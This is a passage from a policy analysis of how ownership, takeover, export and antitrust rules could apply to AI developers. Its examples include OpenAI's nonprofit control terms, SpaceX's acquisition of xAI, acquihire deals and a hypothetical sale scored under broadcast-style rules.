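- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and it can remove them.
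- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The nonprofit must approve in writing any sale of the company or of its material assets.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

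The last two terms are like a small private version of Section 310(d), because a buyer would need the nonprofit's consent and the state would have time to look at the deal first. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains every material fact, and the attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the agreement gives the attorney general no express power to refuse. After the 21 days, the state would have to go to court to stop the sale, whereas the FCC can block a sale by not approving it.

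OpenAI had published its earlier plan, so outsiders can measure what the review achieved by comparing that plan with the final terms. The final terms are far stronger on paper than the earlier plan, which campaigners at Not For Private Gain describe as an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate philanthropic nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety.

Critics doubt that OpenAI's nonprofit will use its powers. It holds only about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, so its control rests on special shares, much as Murdoch's control of Fox did. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That goes slightly too far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November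 2023. But he returned within days after employees and investors rebelled, which suggests that the legal power is hard to use.

The overlap between the two boards is a more concrete weakness. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit needed only two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The rest may serve on both, in which case they supervise themselves. The agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties from the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

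The California agreement also shows that a review can lead to promises that have little to do with its subject, in this case whether charitable assets serve humanity. The first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, subject to the directors' legal duties, and the preamble cites the company's jobs and tax revenue as benefits to the state.

Charity officials could conduct this kind of review only because the developer happened to grow out of a nonprofit. No charity controls Google or SpaceX. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it did not grow out of a nonprofit, so charity officials have no comparable basis for reviewing it.

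### SpaceX buys xAI

On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes Grok and had bought the social network X a year earlier. The price was $250 billion, and the combined company was worth about $1.25 trillion, according to Tech Brew's *Mergers and X-quisitions*. Musk said the aim was to build AI data centers in space. Skeptics saw the deal as a rescue because xAI was spending about $1 billion a month and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue.

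SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), treats the merger as one between companies "under common control". That largely explains why regulators had so little to review in one of the biggest acquisitions in history.

Antitrust law exempts a purchase from advance notice if the same person already holds at least half of the votes in both companies. Musk held well over half of the votes in SpaceX. If he also held at least half in xAI, their merger needed no filing. The government could still have challenged it, but would have struggled to show that merging two companies Musk already ran would harm competition between them.

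A much smaller transaction did need clearance. Tesla, Musk's car company, had to notify the government before exchanging its $2 billion investment in xAI for SpaceX shares. The filings named Musk as the seller, according to Bloomberg Law, probably because antitrust forms list whoever ultimately controls a company. The rules therefore required notice when a minority investor exchanged its shares, but may not have required it for the merger itself.

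CFIUS had no obvious role either, since one American company was buying another. The deal gave xAI's foreign shareholders stakes in a major government contractor, but those stakes were much smaller fractions of a larger company.

The FCC licenses SpaceX needs to operate its Starlink satellites apparently made no difference to its purchase of xAI. Musk controlled SpaceX before and after the merger, so there was no change of control for the FCC to approve under Section 310(d). The FCC does not review what a license holder buys if the target's business needs no license. The outcome might have differed if xAI had been the buyer, though the FCC usually treats a reorganization under the same owner as a formality.

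SpaceX's FCC licenses may matter more from now on. If Musk sold control of SpaceX, the FCC would have to approve the new owner, who would also acquire Grok. SpaceX could avoid FCC review of Grok's sale by selling xAI separately. SpaceX has also asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites for its orbital data centers. That request gives the agency, and the president who can dismiss its members, some leverage over an AI developer even without a sale.

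A sale of control looks unlikely soon. In its prospectus, SpaceX expected Musk to have 82.4% of the votes after its public offering and to elect a majority of the board through a special class of stock. SpaceX gave investors detailed information about this arrangement, but securities law requires only disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not judge whether one person should control rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI developer.

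### A 51% rule for exports

One American program already imposes ownership conditions on AI developers, but only on those that want its help. Through it, the Commerce Department promotes packages of American AI technology, from chips to finished applications, to foreign buyers. Companies in an approved package may get diplomatic support, faster handling of export licenses and introductions to government lenders, though none of these is guaranteed.

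The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires the owner of the intellectual property in an included model to be at least 51% owned and controlled by Americans. "Countries of concern", which include China, may not own or control the model's owner, and neither may their companies or citizens.

Suppose Americans own 55 of a developer's 100 shares and foreigners own 45, so the developer qualifies. If it then sells 20 new shares to a Gulf fund, Americans own 55 of 120, or about 46%, and it no longer qualifies. A developer that needs huge sums for data centers could lose its status this way even if no one sought control. A listed developer would also find it as hard as listed broadcasters do to identify its foreign shareholders. The FCC has detailed rules for counting stakes held through other companies, but the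 notice does not explain how to count them.

There are two exceptions. The first covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers may be mostly foreign-owned if an American-owned company handles deployment, security and support. This makes sense because the developer need not be involved once the model is running. The exception does not cover models from China or other countries of concern. The second exception lets the Commerce Secretary accept a foreign developer in a package for its own country if that serves the American national interest. For example, a French model could be part of a package for France, but not one for Japan.

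The 51% rule permits far more foreign ownership than the 25% benchmark in broadcasting, and a developer that fails it loses only the government's help with exports. This makes the rule easier to defend in court than a ban, but also a much weaker protection, because a developer that values foreign money more than export assistance can give up the assistance.

### Controlling the model instead of the owner

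In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without regard to who owned their developer. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

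The concern was that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Executives at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the issue, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the whole requirement, ending restrictions that had lasted 18 days. Anthropic said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that it would start restoring access the next day.

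The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said for years that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such use, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. One of the department's two grounds was a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered citizens of every foreign country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the order within weeks.

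The department also did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk in February. The reported hacking risk is a less political explanation, but without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether a competitor's model would have been treated the same way.

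A control on models can work much faster than a review of owners. The June order took effect within hours, while CFIUS may need months and the FCC sometimes takes most of a year. A control on models also does not depend on a sale, so it can reach a company whose founders never give up control. The June order cut off foreign engineers from the models they worked on, but it did not affect foreign shareholders' stakes, who ran Anthropic, or what the company would build next.

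Export controls can also widen the review of foreign ownership. CFIUS's definition of critical technology includes emerging technologies that the Commerce Department controls under the Export Control Reform Act, and the June letter relied on that act's section on such technologies. For 18 days, Anthropic was therefore arguably a critical technology business, and some foreign investors would have had to notify CFIUS before buying even a small stake with a board seat. That duty presumably ended when the department withdrew the letter. A lasting export control on frontier models would extend CFIUS's reach over their developers without a new ownership law, but it would still not cover American buyers.

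## Could broadcast-style review work for takeovers of AI developers?

Only a new law could bring a wholly American takeover of an AI developer under a review like the FCC's. Such a review would work fairly well if a buyer acquired most of a developer's votes, but much less well for the deals large technology companies usually make, in which they fund a developer, sell it computing power or hire its staff without buying the company.

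### Rules for a whole industry

Sitaraman argues in *The Regulation of Foreign Platforms* that governments should set ownership rules for whole industries before they act against particular companies. The first attempts to ban TikTok prompted the 2022 law review article, but it uses "platform" broadly, for banks, communications networks, transport and energy companies that other businesses depend on. The United States has restricted foreign control of such companies since the First Congress, beginning with Alexander Hamilton's plans for a national bank.

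The article criticizes two groups. One opposes nearly all restrictions for the sake of an open internet. The other wants officials to examine each foreign company, identify the specific danger, and negotiate safeguards and audits, much as CFIUS does. Sitaraman objects that the second approach is very hard to administer, and CFIUS's shortage of monitoring staff supports his objection.

Older industry rules, by contrast, usually required a foreign company to get a license or charter before it could operate, and Congress sometimes granted entry only if the company's home country treated American companies the same way. Many rules also separated ownership from control, for instance by requiring American directors. Policymakers wanted this separation because it let foreigners invest without giving them much say, though corporate lawyers usually regard it as a problem because managers may neglect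 the owners' interests.

The contrast between general rules and individual review is weaker in broadcasting than the article suggests, because the FCC decides each petition to exceed the 25% benchmark individually.

### Separating cloud computing from AI models

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extends the argument to domestic companies. It divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and all three also develop models or own part of a company that does. Such a cloud company could charge its own developer less than it charges rival developers, or give it scarce computing power first.

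Their main remedy is structural separation, a rule that keeps a company out of a particular line of business. Cloud companies would sell computing power to all developers, much as a utility sells electricity, but could not develop models themselves. They cite as precedent the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Without such a rule, a railroad could favor its own coal over another shipper's.

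They argue that a separation is easier to enforce than a rule about conduct. A regulator enforcing a separation only has to establish that a company is in the forbidden business, while one enforcing equal treatment has to compare the prices and service that each customer gets, or wait for complaints from companies that may be afraid to offend their supplier.

The railroads also show how that simplicity can fail. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. A ban on cloud companies owning AI developers would have to specify how large a stake counts and whether it must carry voting rights. Otherwise a cloud company could comply by moving its models into a company it partly owned.

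*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, an article on the history of such rules, describes a milder version that lets a company keep both businesses if it runs them through separate affiliates. Google could then keep Gemini in a separate subsidiary. But the subsidiary would still depend on Google for money, and the CMA rejected a similar arrangement for Sky News partly for that reason.

Complete separation would be expensive. Google would have to sell Gemini or its cloud business, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose investors that have supplied them with money and computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman expect more innovation overall, because internet services grew quickly when regulators kept them separate from the networks that carried them. Those services needed far less capital than a frontier model does, so the comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly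 and Artificial Intelligence* also recommends publicly owned cloud capacity so that the government does not depend on a few contractors. If developers could rent it too, it might replace some of the computing power they lost.

The two scholars want rules in place before the industry settles. Antitrust cases usually come after the harm, target one company at a time and depend on judges who may know little about the technology. If legislators wait until they fully understand a new industry, its leading companies may by then be powerful enough to block regulation.

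### Regulating the developer as a company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that laws cover companies rather than individual models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Five to ten American companies were working at the frontier when the paper was written. Many earlier proposals would have applied to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, showed the weakness of that approach by outperforming many larger models in mathematics and coding because it spent more time reasoning about each question.

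Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, whose safety depends on how they operate from day to day. A developer might let a foreign government steal its technical secrets, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard, without changing any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss takeovers, but their argument is relevant to them because a new owner could do either of these things. They leave open what duties a covered company should have, and mention options from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo.

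Other proposals come close to ownership review. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants large developers to tell the federal government every quarter how far they have automated their own research, and to report material changes within four business days. Congress could require developers to report pending changes of control too. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) lists proposals to stop chip designers from investing in AI developers and to scrutinize the largest cloud companies' partnerships more closely.

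None of these proposals would require a buyer to get a regulator's consent just for taking control of an AI developer. A law that did so could use Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of a developer, but it would need its own definition of control.

### Influence without shares

A regulator of AI developers would have no license to withhold, so it would need another sanction. Congress could copy Britain's rule that a deal closed without a required approval is void, which would deny the buyer valid title to the shares. Any such law would face First Amendment limits that broadcast ownership rules have largely avoided.

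Even a complete record of a developer's shareholders may not show who has influence over it. By Vaithyanathan's count, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and they found that nearly all fell outside merger law. A company that supplies a developer with computing power can learn about the developer's plans and the demand for its models from ordinary billing, even if the two compete.

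Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how hard this influence is to classify. British law recognizes three levels of control, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*: material influence, actual control and legal control. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, the exclusive supplier of its computing power and the exclusive licensee of its technology. During the CMA's inquiry, the companies loosened the supply agreement and OpenAI found other investors. These changes helped persuade the CMA that Microsoft did not have actual control. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% and gave up its right to match other suppliers' offers. It was now a less important supplier and, formally, a large shareholder, but still below the legal threshold for control.

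The CMA's review of Google's partnership with Anthropic emphasized that the computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive, according to the law firm Weil. That is reasonable evidence of independence, but a developer can also become dependent on several suppliers by promising them large sums. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that money is due over several years. These agreements give suppliers no vote, but a supplier might gain considerable leverage if the developer could not pay.

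### Open models, founders and governments

Blocking a takeover would do little to keep an open-weight model from the buyer, which could download it. The review would still affect who develops the next model, because that depends on staff and computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will disperse power much, because the models' developers rely on the same few chip and cloud companies. They point out that Google published the code of its Android phone system, yet Google and Apple still dominate the market for phone operating systems.

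The owner people worry about may also already be in place, as Elon Musk was at xAI. Reviewing sales could even entrench a founder by discouraging other people from making offers.

A government can control what a developer does without owning it. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Ownership reviews can add to this power. In 2025 the government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel after obtaining a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) warns that CFIUS may ask for governance restrictions in other sensitive deals. If an AI developer accepted similar terms, the government would gain a lasting role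 in running the company from a review meant to keep out a dangerous owner.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Companies can also acquire most of what makes a developer valuable without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of the AI start-up Inflection and 70 of its employees. It paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, who received cash as they would have in a sale, but the company continued to exist.

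Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire. Amazon used the same approach with the start-up Adept, hiring its founders and about two-thirds of its staff. According to Obhan and Chimni in *The company is not the capability*, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion in 2025 in a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf, without buying the company. They argue that a buyer may acquire an AI company, its code and its patents and still lack the ability to keep developing its technology. A rule that covers only those assets can therefore miss the most important part of a deal.

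Britain's competition authority, the CMA, has looked beyond a deal's legal form. Its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) treated the hiring and related agreements as a merger. According to the CMA's summary, quoted by Computer Weekly, a team's knowledge is central to developing a chatbot, so acquiring a team "even without further assets" could fall under merger law. The CMA then cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. Brazil's competition authority also ordered a review, using a discretionary power over deals below its normal revenue threshold.

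American officials have been slower to settle the question. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was examining these arrangements more closely, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the agencies not to let companies use them to avoid ordinary merger review. Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026) reports that in March the FTC's top antitrust official said the arrangements appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements.

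The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia on that suspicion. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a license for the technology of Groq, an AI chip designer, and hired Groq's founder and several executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that investigators have asked Nvidia for information and could seek fines, but will probably not undo the deal. Nvidia can reply that Groq still exists and is free to license its technology to others. The department would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though Groq was not sold.

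The government still reviews conventional purchases in the usual way. In October 2026 the Justice Department was examining Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the department wanted to know whether Nvidia would control an important distribution point for AI. The two inquiries suggest that the government can review a deal much more easily when the parties call it a purchase.

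### A hypothetical sale

Suppose an American AI developer has these owners:

| Owner | Share of equity | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 15% | 52% |
| American cloud supplier | 27% | None |
| Foreign state funds | 38% | None |
| American public shareholders | 20% | 48% |

The founder sells all of these shares to a rival American developer in which foreigners hold 30% of the equity and votes. For simplicity, suppose that Congress has applied all four broadcast instruments to AI developers with little change.

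Under change-of-control review, the rival needs approval because it acquires 52% of the votes, even though only 15% of the equity changes hands. A rule that applied only to purchases of at least 25% of the equity would not cover the sale.

At many companies, founder shares lose their extra votes when someone else buys them. If that happened here, the rival would hold 15 of the 35 voting shares, or about 43%. It would not have legal control, but it might control the company in practice if the other votes were spread among thousands of people who seldom attend meetings. A good rule would cover that possibility, though the rival would probably dispute whether it applied.

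**Foreign ownership cap.** The state funds' 38% already exceeds the 25% benchmark for equity, so the developer needs permission before any sale takes place. The rival's foreign shareholders then add a little equity and a much larger voting interest:

- Equity: 38% + (30% × 15%) = 42.5%
- Votes: 30% × 100% = 30%

The second figure uses 100% because the rival holds a majority of the developer's votes. The developer therefore needs further permission for foreign votes, even though no foreigner has bought its shares. If foreigners held only 20% of the rival, their voting interest in the developer would also be 20%, which would not exceed the voting benchmark.

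A limit on holding many outlets, applied to AI, might bar any owner from controlling developers that together have more than 30% of all chatbot use. A rival with 20% then could not buy a developer with 15%, but an oil company with no AI business could.

A cross-ownership limit might also stop a cloud company from owning an AI developer, but whether it applied to the cloud supplier would depend on how it counted non-voting equity. One possible model is a rule the FCC adopted in 1999 for investors that supply more than 15% of a broadcast station's programming. The rule counts such an investor as an owner if it holds more than 33% of the total value of the station's equity and debt.

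Suppose the AI developer has $100 billion of equity and $50 billion of debt, including $30 billion owed to the cloud supplier. The supplier's $27 billion of equity and $30 billion of debt make up 38% of the $150 billion total. A version of the FCC's rule that covered suppliers of computing power would count the supplier as an owner, while a test based on votes would give its stake no weight.

**Security review.** CFIUS would probably have no authority over the sale, because the buyer is American and its foreign shareholders do not control it. It might also lack authority over the state funds if they had no board seats or access to technical information. A review like Team Telecom's would be more useful, because the application for a change of control would let security officials examine all the foreign owners and ask for limits on the funds' access to data and technology.

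### The same deal without a sale

Now suppose the founder keeps the shares. The rival pays the developer $10 billion for a non-exclusive license to its models, then hires the founder and most of the research staff. The developer distributes the money to its shareholders. The state funds receive $3.8 billion, the cloud supplier $2.7 billion, the public $2 billion and the founder $1.5 billion. The rival can build the next model with the team it wanted, but the four instruments give very different results:

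| Instrument | Sale of the founder's shares | License-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| Change-of-control review | Approval needed | Probably none, since the founder still has 52% of the votes |
| Foreign ownership cap | New permission needed for foreign votes | No change in foreign ownership |
| Limit on combined use | Exceeded at once | Not exceeded until users move to the rival |
| Security review | Possible if linked to the change of control | No application to start a review |

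The FCC's six factors for actual control would not solve the problem. They would help a regulator find out who runs the old company and receives its profits, but the rival doesn't need to run that company, because the people who could build a new model have left.

A better rule would treat the license and the hiring as one transaction. For example, it could require approval if a large developer licensed another developer's models and hired more than half of its research staff within a year. The large developer might hire only 49% to avoid review, but the other developer would then keep about half of its researchers and be more likely to continue as a competitor. The rule should apply to agreements between companies and leave individual researchers free to change jobs.

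### Who and what the law would cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would spare most start-ups, and lawmakers could explain it more easily than a measure of computing power. Companies might divide their spending among several subsidiaries to stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies.

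A test based on size alone would miss a small developer with an important discovery. A review could apply whenever the buyer or the target is a covered company. That would include a leading developer's purchase of a start-up but exclude ordinary sales between small companies. It would still miss independent developers with low costs and dangerous models, a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge in their own proposal.

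The definition of control should name specific powers. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control, Transformer's *Who will 'control' OpenAI?* pointed out that the company had not defined the word precisely. The later agreement with California was more useful because it specified who could appoint directors, stop a model and approve a sale. An AI law could list similar powers, along with a majority of votes, vetoes over budgets and exclusive rights to a developer's technology.

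A broad definition would also cover routine investments, as Vaithyanathan warns. As a compromise, the rules could require notice when an investor or supplier gained substantial influence, and approval only when it gained control. Officials could then follow a relationship like Microsoft's with OpenAI as it changed, without approving every contract. The regulator would still need to consider small changes together, or a company could gradually acquire control without approval.

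### The test and the reviewer

An AI law could limit the review to competition, security and the number of independent developers, which would leave less room for unrelated promises than the FCC's public-interest test does. Officials would need a better measure of a developer's size than its number of chatbot users. A company may use its most capable model internally before releasing it, so it could have unusual power even with few customers. Computing capacity and research spending would be useful additional evidence.

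An AI law could divide the work among several reviewers, as Britain does for media mergers. Competition officials could examine the market, while technical specialists could assess the developers' models and security. ARI would let accredited private organizations help with safety examinations but would leave every binding decision to the government. Leaving binding decisions to the government makes sense for takeovers too, because a private assessor might hope for future work from the buyer.

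*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a similar problem in OpenAI's June proposal for testing new models. The government would have to evaluate each model but could not block its release, and a developer could proceed if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish on time. She also notes that because there are about five frontier companies, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

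Automatic approval of a takeover at a deadline would have the same weakness, because an understaffed agency might let a dangerous buyer through. Congress could require a short first review of all covered deals, a longer one for those that raise a specific concern, and a published explanation for any extension. It could also charge buyers fees to pay for reviewers. Long delays are particularly harmful in this industry because a developer's researchers may leave while its future is uncertain.

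### Remedies and existing owners

A purchase should need the regulator's approval before it closes, because undoing it later, as China did with Manus, cannot take back technical secrets the companies have already shared. Regulators can usually supervise the sale of an overlapping business more easily than a promise to keep two teams independent, but an AI developer may have no business that is easy to split off. Officials might then have to choose between blocking the deal and enforcing promises about access to models, data and computing power.

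Remedies for a license-and-hire deal are weaker, because a government should not order researchers to return to their old employer. It could fine the companies, cancel exclusive rights or require the old employer to offer the same license to competitors. These measures would help another developer use the technology but would not give it the researchers.

Founders who already have control are a harder case. The law could let them keep their existing shares but require review of the next transfer of control, including one through inheritance or bankruptcy. This would fall between Italy's protection of the dominant owner and Russia's forced sales. The law could also require approval before a founder gained additional votes.

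Reviewing takeovers would prevent some future concentration without punishing people for companies they had built legally. It would not stop a founder who kept the same votes from using them badly. A continuing fitness test like Ofcom's could address that, but it would give officials the same wide discretion.

### Would it cut off capital?

Developers need enormous sums for computing power, and a review that leaves fewer possible buyers could lower the value of their shares. Investors might then demand a larger stake for the same money. Foreign funds might also choose a developer in another country if they expected a long American review.

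Advance approval of passive stakes, which broadcasters can already request, would reduce this problem. Investors also already fund developers that no outsider can take over, including SpaceX. This suggests that many investors do not need the prospect of a takeover, although they may need to be able to sell their shares freely.

Separating cloud companies from developers would be more disruptive than reviewing a change of control, because developers would lose some of their largest investors. A law could allow cloud companies to keep small non-voting stakes while limiting exclusive contracts and their access to competitors' plans. That would preserve some funding, but the regulator would have to monitor the companies' conduct, which Narechania and Sitaraman wanted to avoid.

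### Would it protect incumbents?

A new company may attract investors partly because an industry leader might buy it. If the law made such purchases difficult, some start-ups would never raise the money to start. Compliance costs can have a similar effect. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leading developers.

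An ownership review would burden companies mainly when they were sold, and a high spending threshold would exempt sales among smaller companies. Start-ups could still sell to a buyer outside the leading group. Narechania and Sitaraman also cite economic research on "kill zones", markets where investors avoid start-ups because they expect a dominant platform to crush them. Preventing that platform from buying every successful rival might encourage more competition, though the platform could still copy its rivals.

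Officials are suspicious of rules that may help the largest companies. When AI companies sought an antitrust exemption to slow development together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An ownership limit has nearly the opposite effect, because it restricts large companies' growth. But it could still protect them if it kept a well-funded outsider from buying a weak developer and competing with them.

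### Would developers move abroad?

A company can move its headquarters more easily than a television station can move its transmitter. Manus's move to Singapore did not stop China from undoing its sale to Meta, but a smaller country might not have been able to undo it.

The United States could apply its law to any developer with substantial American sales or research, wherever it was incorporated. To avoid review, a developer would then have to give up its American customers as well as move abroad. Penalties on distributors, like those in the TikTok law, could help enforce this rule. But they would do little against a foreign developer that released open weights, because Americans could keep using copies even if the developer closed all its American offices.

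Under broad jurisdiction, several countries could claim the right to approve the same takeover. A company might then need permission from each, and one government could demand changes that another opposed. Limiting review to countries where the developer has major research operations or many customers would reduce the number of approvals, but takeovers of large developers would still need more than one.

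### Would it give politicians too much leverage?

Paramount's experience at the FCC is the best argument against giving another agency power over large deals. A formally independent commission would offer little protection now that the president can probably dismiss its members.

Supporters can reply that the government already has this kind of leverage. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy organization, calls the administration's treatment of frontier models a "de facto AI model licensing system". It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, provided they are disclosed and subject to court review and possibly a congressional override. Similar limits on takeover reviews would give a company specific requirements to enforce in court. Anthropic largely lacked these when it had 90 minutes to obey an unpublished order.

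The reply is only partly convincing, because a company with a pending sale, like Paramount, can rarely wait for a judge to rule. A fixed ban on controlling two leading developers would give officials less to bargain with, but it would not stop an unsuitable buyer who controls no other AI company. Founders who never sold would avoid pressure from officials during a sale, and so have another reason to keep their votes.
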